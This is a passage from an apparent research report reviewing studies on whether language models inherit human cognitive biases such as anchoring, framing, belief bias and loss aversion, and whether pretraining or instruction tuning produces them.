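A corpus contains explanations of human behaviour as well as examples of it. Some explanations are scientific, and others are proverbs and common sense ("once bitten, twice shy"). A model may apply these descriptions when it answers in the first person. Yechiam and Tarabeih's lottery experiment showed how easily this can happen when the description is in the prompt, and it could also happen when the description is in the pretraining data.

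If a model learns a bias from descriptions of it, the model should show the effect that people report, even if the report is false. The claim that hunger makes judges harsher is a good test, because the evidence for it is weak but the study behind it is famous. If a model in the role of a judge became stricter just before lunch, the most likely explanation would be that its training text included descriptions of the study.

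If a model learns a bias this way, it should also show the bias more strongly on a famous problem than on a new one with the same structure. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this contamination by writing new problems. Other researchers have stayed close to the classic numbers. For example, some have asked models to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, a choice that appears in many accounts of prospect theory.

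### Inference from a speaker's wording

A model can learn what listeners infer from a phrase like "half full" without reasoning about anyone's intentions. If writers tend to use "half full" for cups that someone has been filling, the phrase makes text about filling more probable, and a model that predicts well will respond to it much as a listener does. Questions work the same way. A manager who asks whether you plan to spend more than 74 percent of a budget implies that 74 percent is a reasonable figure.

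An experimenter can separate this route from word association by telling the model that a computer picked the number or phrase at random. The wording is then no evidence of what the speaker thinks, so an effect that depends on such inferences should shrink. An effect of word association should remain, because the model still reads the same words. Giving both descriptions at once (half full and half empty) should also remove the inference.

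### Effects that prediction creates by itself

A model might also develop a human-like bias without learning it from biased writing. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Most of what people write is believable, so a model makes better predictions if it expects believable conclusions. People may likewise have developed this habit because it serves them well in familiar situations. On this account, the model would lean towards believable conclusions even if everyone who wrote its training text reasoned with perfect logic.

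A model's errors can help show whether it merely copied human answers. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3, the cards named in the rule. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models both did better when the rule described a realistic situation. But the models chose the matching pair less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. A model that had merely copied human answers should have made the same mistake as people. This evidence is modest, because in some cases the models' errors looked more human when the team scored their answers differently.

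Other biases have no obvious human source. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Llama 3.1 chose the first option in 58 percent of cases. It also favoured certain labels, and with one combination of labels and wording it picked the option marked with a percent sign 99 percent of the time. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but hardly anyone prefers an answer because of a percent sign. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choosing between products or papers favoured descriptions written by a model more often than human judges did. Marin-Llobet and colleagues think this preference is unlikely to come from the training data.

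Where this route operates, a model should have biases that people lack, and arbitrary details such as labels should change them. The same route can also lead a model to match people on a language-based bias without having learned it from biased writing.

### The rival prediction: visible in text

Imitation and textbook knowledge are the routes that threaten the sorting hypothesis, because neither requires the model to share the human cause. Suppose that a trigger T, such as a threat, puts a person into a bodily state S, and that the state changes their behaviour B. The probability of the behaviour given the trigger is then

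P(B | T) = Σ P(B | S, T) · P(S | T),

where the sum runs over the possible bodily states. The writers' bodies have already done this sum. What reaches the corpus is the left-hand side, in sentences about people who faced a threat and then played safe. Pretraining rewards a model for matching P(B | T), and it can do so without representing S. Suri and colleagues' example of mortality rates and avoidance is a case of this.

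If writers never mention the trigger, the corpus shows only P(B), the average of P(B | T) over all the circumstances in which people were writing. A model can learn how cautious people usually are, but it cannot learn to become more cautious when the trigger is present. For example, few people who describe turning down a bet mention having taken propranolol, a beta-blocker.

This suggests an alternative to the sorting hypothesis, that a bias transfers when both its trigger and its effect are visible in text, regardless of what connects them in people. The two must appear close enough together for the model to relate them, and often enough to influence what it learns. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use, so a single obscure report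 should have little effect.

Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, rejects the idea that models have cognitive biases. He argues that they have no cognition to be biased, and that every bias in their output comes from the language in their training data. His objection is about the cause of bias, whereas this report defines bias only by behaviour. But if Torrielli is right about the data, his argument supports the rival prediction, because a corpus in which many people are frightened contains the effects of fear, just as it contains stereotypes about nurses.

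| Bias | Are trigger and effect visible in text? | Sorting hypothesis | Visible-in-text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number in the question | Yes, for example in asking prices and counteroffers | Present | Present |
| Anchoring on a number that someone merely happened to see | Rarely; writers do not mention it | Present if association causes it | Absent or weak |
| Loss aversion in risky bets | Yes; people describe both the possible loss and the refusal | Absent or weak | **Present** |
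| Caution after fear, risk taking after anger | Yes, when writers name or describe the emotion | Absent | **Present** |
| Lower loss aversion after a beta-blocker | Rarely, outside research papers | Absent | Absent or weak |
| Harsher rulings when hungry | Mainly in accounts of one famous study | Absent | Present if the model applies what it has read |

The two predictions agree about ordinary anchoring, so finding it in a model does not help to choose between them. Fear and loss aversion are the informative cases. (The second row is less clear than it looks, because prediction from context might create that effect even if no writer ever recorded it.)

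The rival prediction is also easier than the sorting hypothesis to adjust after the fact, because almost anything people do appears somewhere in a corpus of trillions of words. Researchers would therefore have to measure how visible a bias is in the text before testing any models, for example by counting how often passages about fear also describe a cautious choice. Some developers publish their models' training data, so such a count is possible in principle.

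### Before and after instruction tuning

Any of these routes could operate during pretraining, but a bias could also enter during post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from instructions paired with good responses. Their paper, *Instructed to Bias*, tested belief bias, the decoy effect (people favour an option more when a clearly worse alternative to it is added) and the certainty effect (people give extra weight to a sure outcome).

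Their test of the certainty effect uses two pairs of gambles. In the control pair, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the treatment pair, the chances are 80 and 100 percent, four times as high. For any consistent valuation u,

0.20 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000) exactly when 0.80 · u(4,000) > u(3,000),

so anyone who takes the $4,000 gamble in one pair should take it in the other. People often switch to the sure $3,000. The bias score is the share of treatment answers that pick the $3,000 option minus the share of control answers that do.

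The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, a later version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that had also learned from human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. Belief bias on invalid arguments rose even more consistently. None of the three base models scored above 0.05, and their tuned versions scored between 0.31 and 0.65. Results for the decoy effect were mixed, partly because the base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option.

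These results suggest that the biases come from post-training, but the base version of GPT-3 may have been too weak at the logic problems to show belief bias. Across the versions of GPT-3, that bias rose together with accuracy on the problems.

A base model may also have a bias that the format of the question hides. Itzhak and colleagues scored base models by the probability they gave to each possible answer. They also tried putting a few unrelated examples before each question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to make the format clear. This raised the base Mistral's certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31 without any instruction tuning, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models still scored low.

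Lampinen and colleagues' results also conflict with the view that bias comes only from post-training. Their base models, including Google's PaLM 2, showed clear belief bias on syllogisms, and the instruction-tuned models did not differ from them consistently. PaLM 2 was a stronger model than most of those in *Instructed to Bias*, which may be why its bias was easier to detect. Size does not fully explain the difference, though, because content also strongly influenced the answers of the much smaller Gemma 7B.

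### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing models before and after tuning cannot show whether the tuning data created a bias or brought out one that was already there. In their later study, Itzhak and colleagues tried to find out by swapping the tuning data of two models, a method they call cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the developers of both had published their training data and methods. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks. The standard tuned versions differ sharply on some biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, for example, OLMo scores −0.32 and T5 scores 0.50.

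The team first repeated each model's usual tuning three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of some parameters. This showed how much of a bias score is due to chance. They then tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each, for a total of 12 models. They tested each model for 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark of managerial decisions, with 1,000 test cases per bias, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias.

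Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the team could ask which lists were alike. If biases come from instruction data, models tuned on Flan should resemble each other, whichever base model they started from. If biases come from pretraining, the six OLMo models should resemble each other and so should the six T5 models. The team measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

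(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight and well-separated groups, and 0 means that the grouping explains nothing.

Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. An algorithm that searched for two natural groups without any information about training also reached 0.104. When the team used a separate score for each scenario instead of one per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both groupings were better than chance. In the same analysis of six models that other developers had tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, grouping by base model gave 0.096 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014.

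The scores for single biases are more varied than this summary suggests. Each figure below is an average over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion appears to depend on the instruction data, with positive scores after training on Tulu-2 and scores around zero after Flan. However, the standard tuned OLMo was also trained on Tulu-2, and it scored −0.02 on loss aversion. Loss aversion is also only one row out of 32, which is probably too little evidence that a bias with a bodily explanation behaves differently from the others.

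### What the swap can and cannot establish

The clustering is real but modest. A score of 0.104 is much closer to no separation than to clean separation, and models with different base models were on average only about 12 percent farther apart than models that shared one. Chance also has a large effect. Three OLMo models trained on identical data with identical settings scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, so a researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported either a strong bias or its opposite.

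The tuning method may have made pretraining look more influential than it is. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weight matrices fixed and trains much smaller matrices whose product is added to them. The model may therefore keep more of its original behaviour than it would if every weight could change. The team allowed relatively large additions and checked that the tuned models recovered at least 85 percent of the usual improvement on a test of knowledge. Results from the Llama2 and Mistral models, which had gone through full tuning, also suggest that pretraining has the stronger influence.

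A more basic difficulty is that "pretraining" here covers more than the training text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. Two models that share a base share all three, along with any quirks in how they pick from a list of options. The experiment therefore shows that something fixed before instruction tuning shapes the pattern of biases, but that something may not be human bias in the corpus. Both models are also tiny by 2026 standards.

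Itzhak and colleagues report the base models' scores for the certainty effect and the two forms of belief bias, and all six lie between −0.03 and 0.09. If pretraining created these biases, they were barely detectable before tuning. The team proposes that pretraining creates a latent bias, which tuning then makes visible. The base Mistral's response to a few examples makes this plausible, but their causal model assumes the latent bias, and the swap does not measure it directly.

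The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. We can write a tuned model's score on some bias as

score = m + b + d + noise,

where m is what instruction tuning adds whatever the data, b is the contribution of the base model and d is the contribution of the particular instruction dataset. All 12 cross-tuned models share m, so it cannot affect how they cluster, and the experiment compares only b with d. *Instructed to Bias* compares models before and after tuning, so it picks up m. Instruction tuning could therefore bring biases out in general while the base model largely determines which ones. Belief bias on invalid arguments fits this description, since it rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5. The sum is a simplification, because the same tuning can push two base models in opposite directions. The certainty effect fell in OLMo, from 0.00 to −0.13, and rose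 in T5.

### Moral biases that appear after fine-tuning

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found biases that seem to come from post-training. They gave moral dilemmas to people and to four assistants. People often judge harm caused by doing nothing less severely than harm caused by acting, which is called omission bias, and the assistants showed this bias more strongly. The assistants also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so they might advise both against doing something and against not doing it. The average gap between the two phrasings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

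To find the source of the biases, the team compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the base model or in Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. So further training does not automatically produce these biases, even when it uses records of human choices. Maier blames the attempt to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

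The preference for "no" is hard to explain as a human bias that passed through text, because people barely have it. Omission bias is harder to reconcile with the sorting hypothesis. Both people and the chatbot have it, but the base model's answers suggest that the chatbot did not get it from the corpus. The chatbot may have acquired it from raters who preferred cautious advice. However, the evidence comes from a single family of models, and a base model's bias can go undetected when the format of the question is unfamiliar, as happened with Mistral.

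This finding does not contradict the cross-tuning experiment, which covered different biases and a narrower kind of post-training. Tulu-2 and Flan train a model to imitate given responses, without using human feedback. In *Instructed to Bias*, the version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback had the highest certainty score.

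## Anchoring: a bias explained by association

The sorting hypothesis and the visible-in-text prediction both imply that a number in a question should pull a model's estimate towards it. They differ on the effect of a number that someone just happened to see. That number should also affect the estimate if association causes anchoring, but should have little or no effect if models learn anchoring from written examples. Researchers have tested models with both kinds of number.

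### Two ways to present an anchor

In the comparison format, which Tversky and Kahneman used with their wheel of fortune, the experimenter asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than some figure, then asks for an estimate. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They then repeated the question in the same conversation without the figure.

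The stray-number format puts an unrelated statement containing a number before the question, with no request to compare that number with the answer. One prompt placed the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Another gave the number of socks in a drawer as 939, followed by a question about how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest.

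Psychologists measure the strength of the effect in the comparison format with the anchor index:

anchor index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose one group sees an anchor of 1,000 fjords and gives a median estimate of 1,400, while another sees 3,000 and gives a median of 2,200. The index is (2,200 − 1,400) / (3,000 − 1,000) = 0.4, so the estimates moved 40 percent as far as the anchors did. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

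Their stray-number questions had only one anchor each, so they compared answers with and without it and averaged the size of the change relative to the answer without it. This measure ignores direction and picks up the random variation between any two answers from the same model. Their version of the anchor index also ignores direction, because they took its absolute value, so a model whose answers moved away from the anchors on a few questions would look more anchored than it was.

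### How strongly anchors move assistants

Huang and colleagues wrote 60 comparison questions and 40 stray-number questions with the help of a language model. Human editors kept those whose answers models were unlikely to have learned, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The team asked most models each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For stray-number questions, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20 percent. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

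| Model | Anchor index | Comparison questions anchored | Stray-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

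Each of the 11 models showed anchoring on between 22 and 61 percent of questions. Four had an average anchoring index within the human range, two were slightly above it and five were below it. The five include the three largest models, so by this measure the more capable models were less anchored than people usually are.

Stray numbers had less effect than comparison questions in eight of the 11 models, although the two criteria differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. One likely reason is that putting a figure in a comparison question suggests it is plausible, unlike showing it on a slot machine. The three exceptions were all small models, including the two smallest. Small models may be worse at recognizing that a number is irrelevant.

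### Base models and the age of Gandhi

All of those models had gone through post-training, so testing them cannot show what text alone produces. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions and with distilled versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested one model of each kind from the Llama and Qwen families, all with seven or eight billion parameters, on 50 questions from earlier anchoring experiments with people.

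One question asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The model saw it alone, after "The slot machine stopped on 64", or after the same sentence with 79. Instead of asking for a free answer, the researchers computed the probability of each of nine possible answers, from 64 to 79, and checked how the anchor changed those probabilities. Their measure was the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | no anchor) − P(answer | anchor)|,

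where the sum runs over the nine answers. If an anchor of 64 takes 10 percentage points of probability from 78 and gives them to 64, the distance is 0.1. Because this measure has no direction, they also checked whether the model's average estimate had moved towards the anchor. By chance, that would happen on about half of the questions.

| Share of questions on which the estimate moved towards the anchor | Low anchor | High anchor |
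|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 92% | 92% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 64% | 78% |
| Llama, distilled | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, base | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen, distilled | 74% | 90% |

The base models moved towards the anchor on at least 92 percent of questions, even though the number was plainly irrelevant. No human rater had rewarded these models for anything, so this is the closest available test of what a model learns from text alone. The result supports the sorting hypothesis. Llama provides better evidence of what models learn from human text, because the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 included text written by other models.

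In the first study, the prompt without an anchor also lacked the slot-machine sentence, so the sentence itself, rather than the number, might have changed the model's answers. A follow-up, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), kept the sentence in every prompt and replaced the number with a string of Xs in the control version. On 100 questions, base Llama's answers still moved towards the anchor in 98 percent of cases with a low anchor and 87 percent with a high one. For base Qwen, the figures were 98 and 95 percent.

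The follow-up also measured how far the estimates moved, as a share of the range of possible answers. Base Llama's estimates moved by 3.5 percent of that range after a low anchor and 4.2 percent after a high one, and base Qwen's by 11.2 and 13.4 percent. The visible-in-text prediction was that such anchors would have a weak effect or none, and Llama's was weak. The consistent direction of the effect favours association, but its size does not rule out the visible-in-text explanation.

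A more serious limitation of both studies is that the anchors were among the nine possible answers. A model might simply give more probability to a number it has just read, which would lower the average estimate after 64 and raise it after 79 without making 67 or 77 any more likely. In the follow-up, the model had to answer with an option's letter instead of the number, but it could still match the number in the slot-machine sentence to the same number in the list. The length of the list also mattered for base Qwen, whose estimates moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 93 percent of questions with nine options but on only 27 percent with two. The result for base Llama barely changed.

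Instruction tuning made the direction of the effect less consistent but did not reliably make the effect smaller. In the follow-up, the tuned Qwen's answers moved further than its base model's, by 14.1 percent of the range after low anchors and 20.2 percent after high ones. Post-training seems to have altered an existing tendency.

High anchors changed the probabilities more than low anchors did. Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upwards. The anchors' distance from the true value may also contribute. Quantities like weights and ages cannot fall below zero, so a high anchor can be much further from the true value than a low one. The analysis controlled for the model's certainty and accuracy, but apparently not for this distance.

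### Why certainty protects a model and accuracy does not

Anchors shifted the answers to some questions much more than others. Owusu and Feldman measured a model's certainty as the highest probability it gave to any answer before it saw an anchor, and its accuracy as the distance between its average estimate and the truth. Anchors had less effect when certainty was higher, and a rise of one standard deviation in certainty went with a fall of about 0.04 in the total variation distance. After they controlled for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference. If a model was confident about Gandhi's age, the slot machine would shift its estimate about equally little whether it was right or wrong.

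The link was clearer after post-training. It was present within each of the two base models (only marginally in Qwen) but nearly disappeared when their results were pooled, probably because the two models express certainty on different scales.

People also anchor more when they are unsure, but some of this apparent similarity between people and models may be simple arithmetic. An anchor that doubles the odds of an answer raises its probability from 50 to 67 percent if the model was unsure, but only from 5 to about 9.5 percent if the model was confident that the answer was wrong. The shift is smaller in the second case even though the anchor is equally strong. Evidence multiplies odds in the same way under Bayes' rule, so a perfectly rational reasoner who mistook the anchor for weak evidence would also anchor more when unsure.

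A model can ignore the anchor when it is certain of the answer and adopt it almost exactly when it has no knowledge of the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the median anchor index of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model's estimate was roughly the anchor itself. People differ from the model in both cases, and they anchor substantially even when they know something about the answer. The paper also notes that using the anchor is arguably rational when a quantity is invented, because the anchor is the only information available.

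### An early null result

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring in a version of GPT-3. They reasoned that GPT-3 would know the answers to classic questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, so they used a quantity it could only estimate, the length of a random string of 40 to 60 punctuation marks.

The researchers wrote the task as computer code. One line set a variable to the anchor, and the next asked for the length of the string. Small anchors were between 10 and 29, and large ones between 71 and 90. The average estimate was 41.5 after a small anchor and 41.3 after a large one. In a version with two anchors, the averages were 41.1 and 39.9. In two further versions, the anchor was the stated length of another string, printed just above, and the effect was reversed. With one such string, for example, the averages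 were 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one.

Several features of this design could explain why the result differs from later ones. In code, unlike in ordinary prose, there is a strict rule that a variable nothing refers to has no effect on the next line, and a model trained on a lot of code would have learned that. Where the anchor came with its own string, the model could also compare the two strings, and a string may seem longer when it follows a short one. Shaki and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer, so they would have missed shifts in probability too small to change that answer.

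The result is therefore weak evidence against the sorting hypothesis, because only a model that can do the task could refute it. The strings averaged 50 characters, and GPT-3's estimates averaged about 41 in the first version. Other work from the period did find anchoring. *CogBias* (2026), which classifies the biases found in models, credits Jones and Steinhardt with demonstrating it in GPT-3 in 2022. ChatGPT's estimates of the Memphis bartender's books also followed the random numbers it had generated.

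### Haggling over a price

In a negotiation, the anchor is an opening offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from the classifieds site Craigslist. Each side had a target price. In one condition, the seller had instructions to open above its target. In another, the buyer also knew that the seller was using this tactic.

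The team scored each deal on a scale where the buyer gets 1 for paying its own target price, 0 for paying an assumed maximum and a negative number for paying more. When GPT-4o played both sides, the buyer's average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 when the seller opened high, and warning the buyer only raised it to −0.35. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. In 32 of 50 negotiations that the team examined closely, the GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening offer than without it, although it had generally paid more.

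In one example, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550 and the buyer had a target of $1,530. Without special instructions, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150. When instructed to open high, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450.

The opening offer rose by $200, but the final price rose by $300. If anchoring alone were responsible, the anchoring index would be 1.5, far above the usual human range. The instruction may also have made the seller less willing to lower the price later, so the experiment may measure tough bargaining as well as anchoring. An opening offer is also relevant to the price, unlike a slot machine, because the buyer can infer something from it about what the seller will accept. The experiment shows that high opening offers work on models, as they do on people, but it is weak evidence of a bias.

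### How far reasoning helps

If people anchor because they answer too quickly, a model that writes out its reasoning first might anchor less. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two models in reasoning mode had the lowest overall rates, 22 and 25 percent. But GPT-4o's rate was 27 percent without a reasoning mode, and these models differ in many other ways.

Changing the prompt of a single model is a better test. Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to think carefully increased the share of anchored questions slightly in both. On comparison questions, a longer procedure, in which the model set out its own criteria for the answer and then reconsidered, cut Llama's share from 38 to 19 percent and Qwen's from 43 to 35 percent. But it raised Qwen's share on stray-number questions from 35 to 50 percent.

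Takenami and colleagues also got mixed results. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as the buyer, a high opening offer lowered the buyer's score by 0.40, about the same as the 0.38 for GPT-4o. The o1 buyer resisted better than GPT-4o only when it was warned about the tactic. Its score then fell by 0.20, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, resisted better than Qwen2.5 with or without the warning.

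Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on managerial decisions, which have no fact to recall. Anchors shifted all seven models' answers in the same direction as they shift people's, by an average of 16 percent of the answer scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed a comparison within one model because its reasoning can be switched off, and its average reasoning ranged from zero to about 620 tokens. Across the models, Kraishan found no reliable link between more reasoning and less anchoring, but with only five anchoring questions, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced the average effect on all five questions, but only by about a tenth.

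Reasoning can help a model that has learned to discount the anchor or can work out the answer without it. Otherwise, more reasoning may only produce more text that treats the anchor as a reasonable starting point.

### Where the number acts inside the model

Huang and colleagues studied the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B using activation patching, which requires running the model three times. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every layer. In the second, they add noise to the representations of important words, including the anchor, which disrupts the answer. In the third, they add the same noise but restore the saved activation for one word at one layer. If this brings the output much closer to that of the first run, the activation at that point mattered to the answer.

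They applied the method to ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the network, and no more than ordinary words like the subject of the question. The model's own answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, arising mostly in the early layers, where the model combines neighbouring tokens into meaningful units.

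But a language model's layers pass information between word positions. If the anchor's position stops mattering halfway through the layers, the anchor may have lost its influence, or its influence may have moved to the position where the model produces its answer. Patching only the anchor's position cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

The follow-up by Owusu and colleagues traced connections between components instead of single positions, and found that the location of the effect depends on the model. The connections that carried it were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, so the same mechanism seems to handle both. Base and tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many, but a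 small set of connections identified in one version did not always reproduce the effect in the other. This suggests that pretraining builds most of the mechanism and that tuning changes which parts matter most.

### The human cause or a by-product of prediction?

This evidence doesn't establish that anchoring has the same cause in models as in people. The best supported cause in people is selective accessibility, in which the comparison with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Huang and colleagues think something similar may happen in models, but their patching results show only where in the model the anchor matters, not whether it makes such facts more available.

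Prediction could produce the effect without this step. A model learns from text in which the numbers in a passage usually have something to do with one another. Let r be the probability that a number in a given kind of context is relevant to the quantity that follows. Good prediction then requires

P(Q | W) = (1 − r) · P(Q) + r · P(Q | W is relevant),

where W is the number in the context and Q the quantity. Suppose a model would guess 20 without the number and 100 if the number were relevant. If r is 0.05, its average estimate is 24. The model has moved towards the anchor, although nobody who wrote its training text need ever have shown anchoring. The formula also suggests why comparison questions have a stronger effect than slot machines (r is higher), and why larger models are less affected by stray numbers (they estimate r better).

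In some experiments, the prompt practically instructs the model to treat r as high. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou, 2024) presented the anchors as hints that "may or may not be relevant" and asked for an educated guess based on the information provided, so a model that used the hints was following its instructions.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models that the same numbers came from either a reliable source or an unrelated random-number generator. A model that treats anchors purely as evidence should ignore the numbers described as random. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to ignoring them, and gpt-oss-120B had an index of only 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model running without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, meaning it followed the random numbers almost completely.

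A formal test found no reliable effect of random anchors on Sonnet 5.5, whereas people anchor even on numbers they know to be random. Of the results here, this comes closest to contradicting the strict sorting hypothesis. GPT-6.1 Sol is less informative because Jhang's preliminary check showed that it already knew too many of the answers, a problem the check did not flag for Sonnet 5.5. However, the test on Sonnet 5.5 may have missed an effect, or post-training may have removed a tendency that its base model had.

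Researchers would have to combine several changes to the standard test to find out whether anchoring has the same cause in a model as in humans. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the test | Copying a recent number | Treating the number as evidence | Selective accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the anchor from the possible answers | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
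| State that a random-number generator chose the anchor | Effect remains | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
| Compare heights, then ask for the width | Effect remains | Effect shrinks | Effect shrinks |
| Suppress the facts that fit the anchor inside the model | Effect remains | Effect mostly remains | **Effect disappears** |

The third change comes from Strack and Mussweiler's Brandenburg Gate experiment. It cannot identify the human cause on its own, because a question about height is also better evidence about height than about width. The comparison question should therefore use a random anchor that is not among the answers. If the anchor still affects estimates of height more than estimates of width, neither copying nor sensible use of evidence explains the result.

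The last change tests the mechanism directly. After asking a model whether the average German car costs more than some high figure, researchers could measure whether words associated with expensive cars become more probable. They could then use activation steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations) to restore those words to their usual probability, and check whether the price estimate also returns to normal. If it does, the model anchors for a reason similar to the human one.

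A base model with published training data, such as OLMo, would be the best subject. Researchers could also estimate r from that data by checking how well a number in one sentence predicts an unrelated quantity in the next. If r were large enough to account for the model's shift, prediction alone would explain the effect.

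## Framing: a bias with both linguistic and emotional explanations

Anchoring has a favoured explanation in people, so the sorting hypothesis makes a clear prediction about it. Risky-choice framing has no favoured explanation, so the hypothesis predicts only that models will show it if its cause in people is linguistic and won't if the cause is emotional. Many models do show it, but researchers use "framing" for several manipulations, some of which change the facts as well as the wording.

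### Six hundred lives in two wordings

The disease problem offers a sure programme and a gamble, in two wordings. Counting the survivors shows that the wordings match.

| Programme | Wording | Survivors | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 for certain | 200 |
| B | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 1/3 × 600 = 200 |
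| C | 400 people will die | 600 − 400 = 200 for certain | 200 |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 600 − 2/3 × 600 = 200 |

All four programmes have the same expected outcome, but the inconsistency depends on something stronger. A and C lead to exactly the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and so do B and D. Let u(n) be the value a person places on n survivors. That person prefers A to B when

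u(200) > 1/3 · u(600) + 2/3 · u(0),

and prefers C to D under the same condition. Anyone who strictly prefers A in one wording and D in the other is therefore being inconsistent, however much or little they like risk.

If the two sides are equal, though, the person is indifferent and can choose A and D without inconsistency. A system that counts only expected survivors is in this position, so even a slight influence from the wording could decide every choice. A large framing effect in a model therefore does not necessarily mean that the wording strongly influences it.

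The framing gap measures the size of the bias as the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. The gap was about 50 percentage points in the original experiment and 22 in the later meta-analysis.

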